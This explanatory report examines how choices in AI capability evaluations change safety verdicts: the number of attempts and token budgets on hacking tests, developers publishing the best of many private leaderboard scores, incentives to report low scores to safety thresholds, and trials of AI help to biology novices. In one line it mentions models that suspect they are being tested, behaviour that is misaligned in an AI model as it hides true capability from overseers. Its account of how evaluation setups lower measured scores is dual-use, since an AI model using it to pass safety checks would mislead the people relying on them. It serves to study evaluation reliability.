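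An evaluator who keeps the same budget can still become more lenient over time, because a fixed small budget may hide more of each new model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. They recommend using the same procedure and the same wide range of budgets for all models being compared against a safety threshold.

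### One model, two verdicts

The number of attempts can decide a verdict by itself. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task on one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In July 2026, the British and American government institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the model completed the whole attack once, so p is about 0.1. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 50% chance of completing the attack at least once. The table applies the formula to the numbers of attempts that Wei and colleagues found in published evaluations of hacking ability.

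| Attempts | Evaluation that allowed this many | Chance of at least one success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 27% | Below |
| 5 | NYU CTF, another set | 41% | Below |
| 10 | The two institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 | 65% | Above |
| 12 | OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini | 72% | Above |
| 30 | Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | Above |

The verdict changes at the seventh attempt, even though the model stays the same. An evaluator could defend any of these numbers by citing someone else who had used it.

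The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is reasonable if an attacker can start over after each failure, as when trying to break into a copied file at home. Wei and colleagues point out that many real targets don't reset after a failed attempt. A website may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, so the attacker may effectively have only one chance. The right number of attempts therefore depends on which attack the threshold covers.

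An evaluator also can't apply the formula to an average success rate over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average is 10%, and after thirty attempts at each task it has still solved only 10% of them.

One success in ten attempts also gives a very rough estimate of p. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%.

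Extra attempts can't make up for a token limit that is too low. AISI found that no model could complete this attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 20 million, p would have been zero for every model, however many attempts it made. The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack in 10% of its attempts, so an evaluator could report its score as either 53% or 10%.

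### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only one result. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that developers like to advertise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many private versions before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

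*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of how much a company gains by publishing the best score among several versions of a model. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The gain should rise with the number of versions, so these figures can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. The simulation can therefore show the direction of the bias, but not its size.

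Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real LMArena site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from the noise. With margins of about 22 points either way, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. In the same way, submitting the lowest of several casualty estimates would tend to make the estimate too low.

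LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Its estimate is probably lower than 22 because more votes reduce noise. LMArena also said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy published in March 2024. If a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

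Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but it doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a version that suits the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model a benefit of the site. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply had not addressed this issue, and that hiding the other versions' scores encouraged companies to game the ranking.

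### Why a safety gate rewards the low score

A high score on a public ranking attracts customers, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities may bring costly safeguards or a delay. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in three ways and gets scores of 20%, 35% and 50%, and the capability threshold is 40%. The developer's marketing staff would want to publish the 50%, but someone who wanted to release the model without further safeguards would prefer the 20%.

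It is also easier to lower a score than to raise it. Anyone can lower it by giving the model poor tools or ending the test early, while raising it takes work to find the best setup and, apart from luck, is limited by the model's abilities. A developer has less incentive to lower the score if the safeguards are already in place, or if it wants to sell the model to security firms.

None of these experiments shows that a developer has chosen a weak test in order to pass, because the researchers built the setups themselves to see how far scores would move. A small token budget isn't evidence of a bad motive either. AISI, which has no model to sell, used a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its earlier work. Habit and a wish to compare new results with old ones are enough to explain a small budget.

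Evidence of intent would have to come from records of every setup the evaluators tried and when they saw each result. Suppose they ran a test with 50 million tokens, saw a score above the threshold and then reported only a run with 2.5 million. That would be hard to explain innocently, but the published score would be the same if they had never run the larger test, so outsiders couldn't distinguish the two cases from the score alone. They can at least check whether a company advertises a higher score for the same model on the same test than it gives in its safety report.

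Requiring evaluators to raise the token budget until the score stops rising would remove much but not all of this freedom. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so someone would still have to decide when to stop. Models that suspect they are being tested also introduce a different kind of error, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes as a problem for most benchmarks.

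### Compared with whom?

Many biological thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, so the result depends on whom the evaluators compare that person with. It also depends on the pass mark and who does the grading.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks using harmless materials to do tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group they came from.

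| What the researchers compared | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks, all participants | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only the last row shows a benefit at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Someone could cite the first row to call the models harmless or the third to call them dangerous. Hong and colleagues had committed in advance to the first row as their main result, so they could not choose one after seeing the data. They were right to give the third row less weight, because making several comparisons raises the probability that at least one will look significant by chance. With five independent comparisons and no real effect, that probability is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

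Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, from 100 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre to 20 billion, because they had supplied too little of one material for the original target to be realistic. A fivefold change could easily affect who passes, but they made it before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either result. Anthropic had no such protection against bias when it went back to the five employees whose survey answers suggested that Opus 4.6 might have crossed a threshold.

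The control group's access to the internet probably made the models look less useful. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, so a control group without it would probably have done worse. Internet access is still the right comparison for judging what AI adds, since a would-be attacker has it anyway.

"No significant difference" is also weaker reassurance than it sounds. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to the success rate rising from 6.6% to about 12%. If a gate let a model through whenever a trial found no significant benefit, a developer could make passing easier by running a smaller trial. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress, and found that the AI group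 was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models from the same period and found a much larger effect. Novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and weren't allowed to use AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so testing only the novices would have understated what the models could do.

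The two studies can both be right, because answering a question about a virus is much easier than growing one. But an assessor has to decide which of them better represents the danger. If the threshold is whether a model could "significantly help" someone with basic training, the laboratory trial suggests that the model hasn't reached it, while the computer study suggests that it has.
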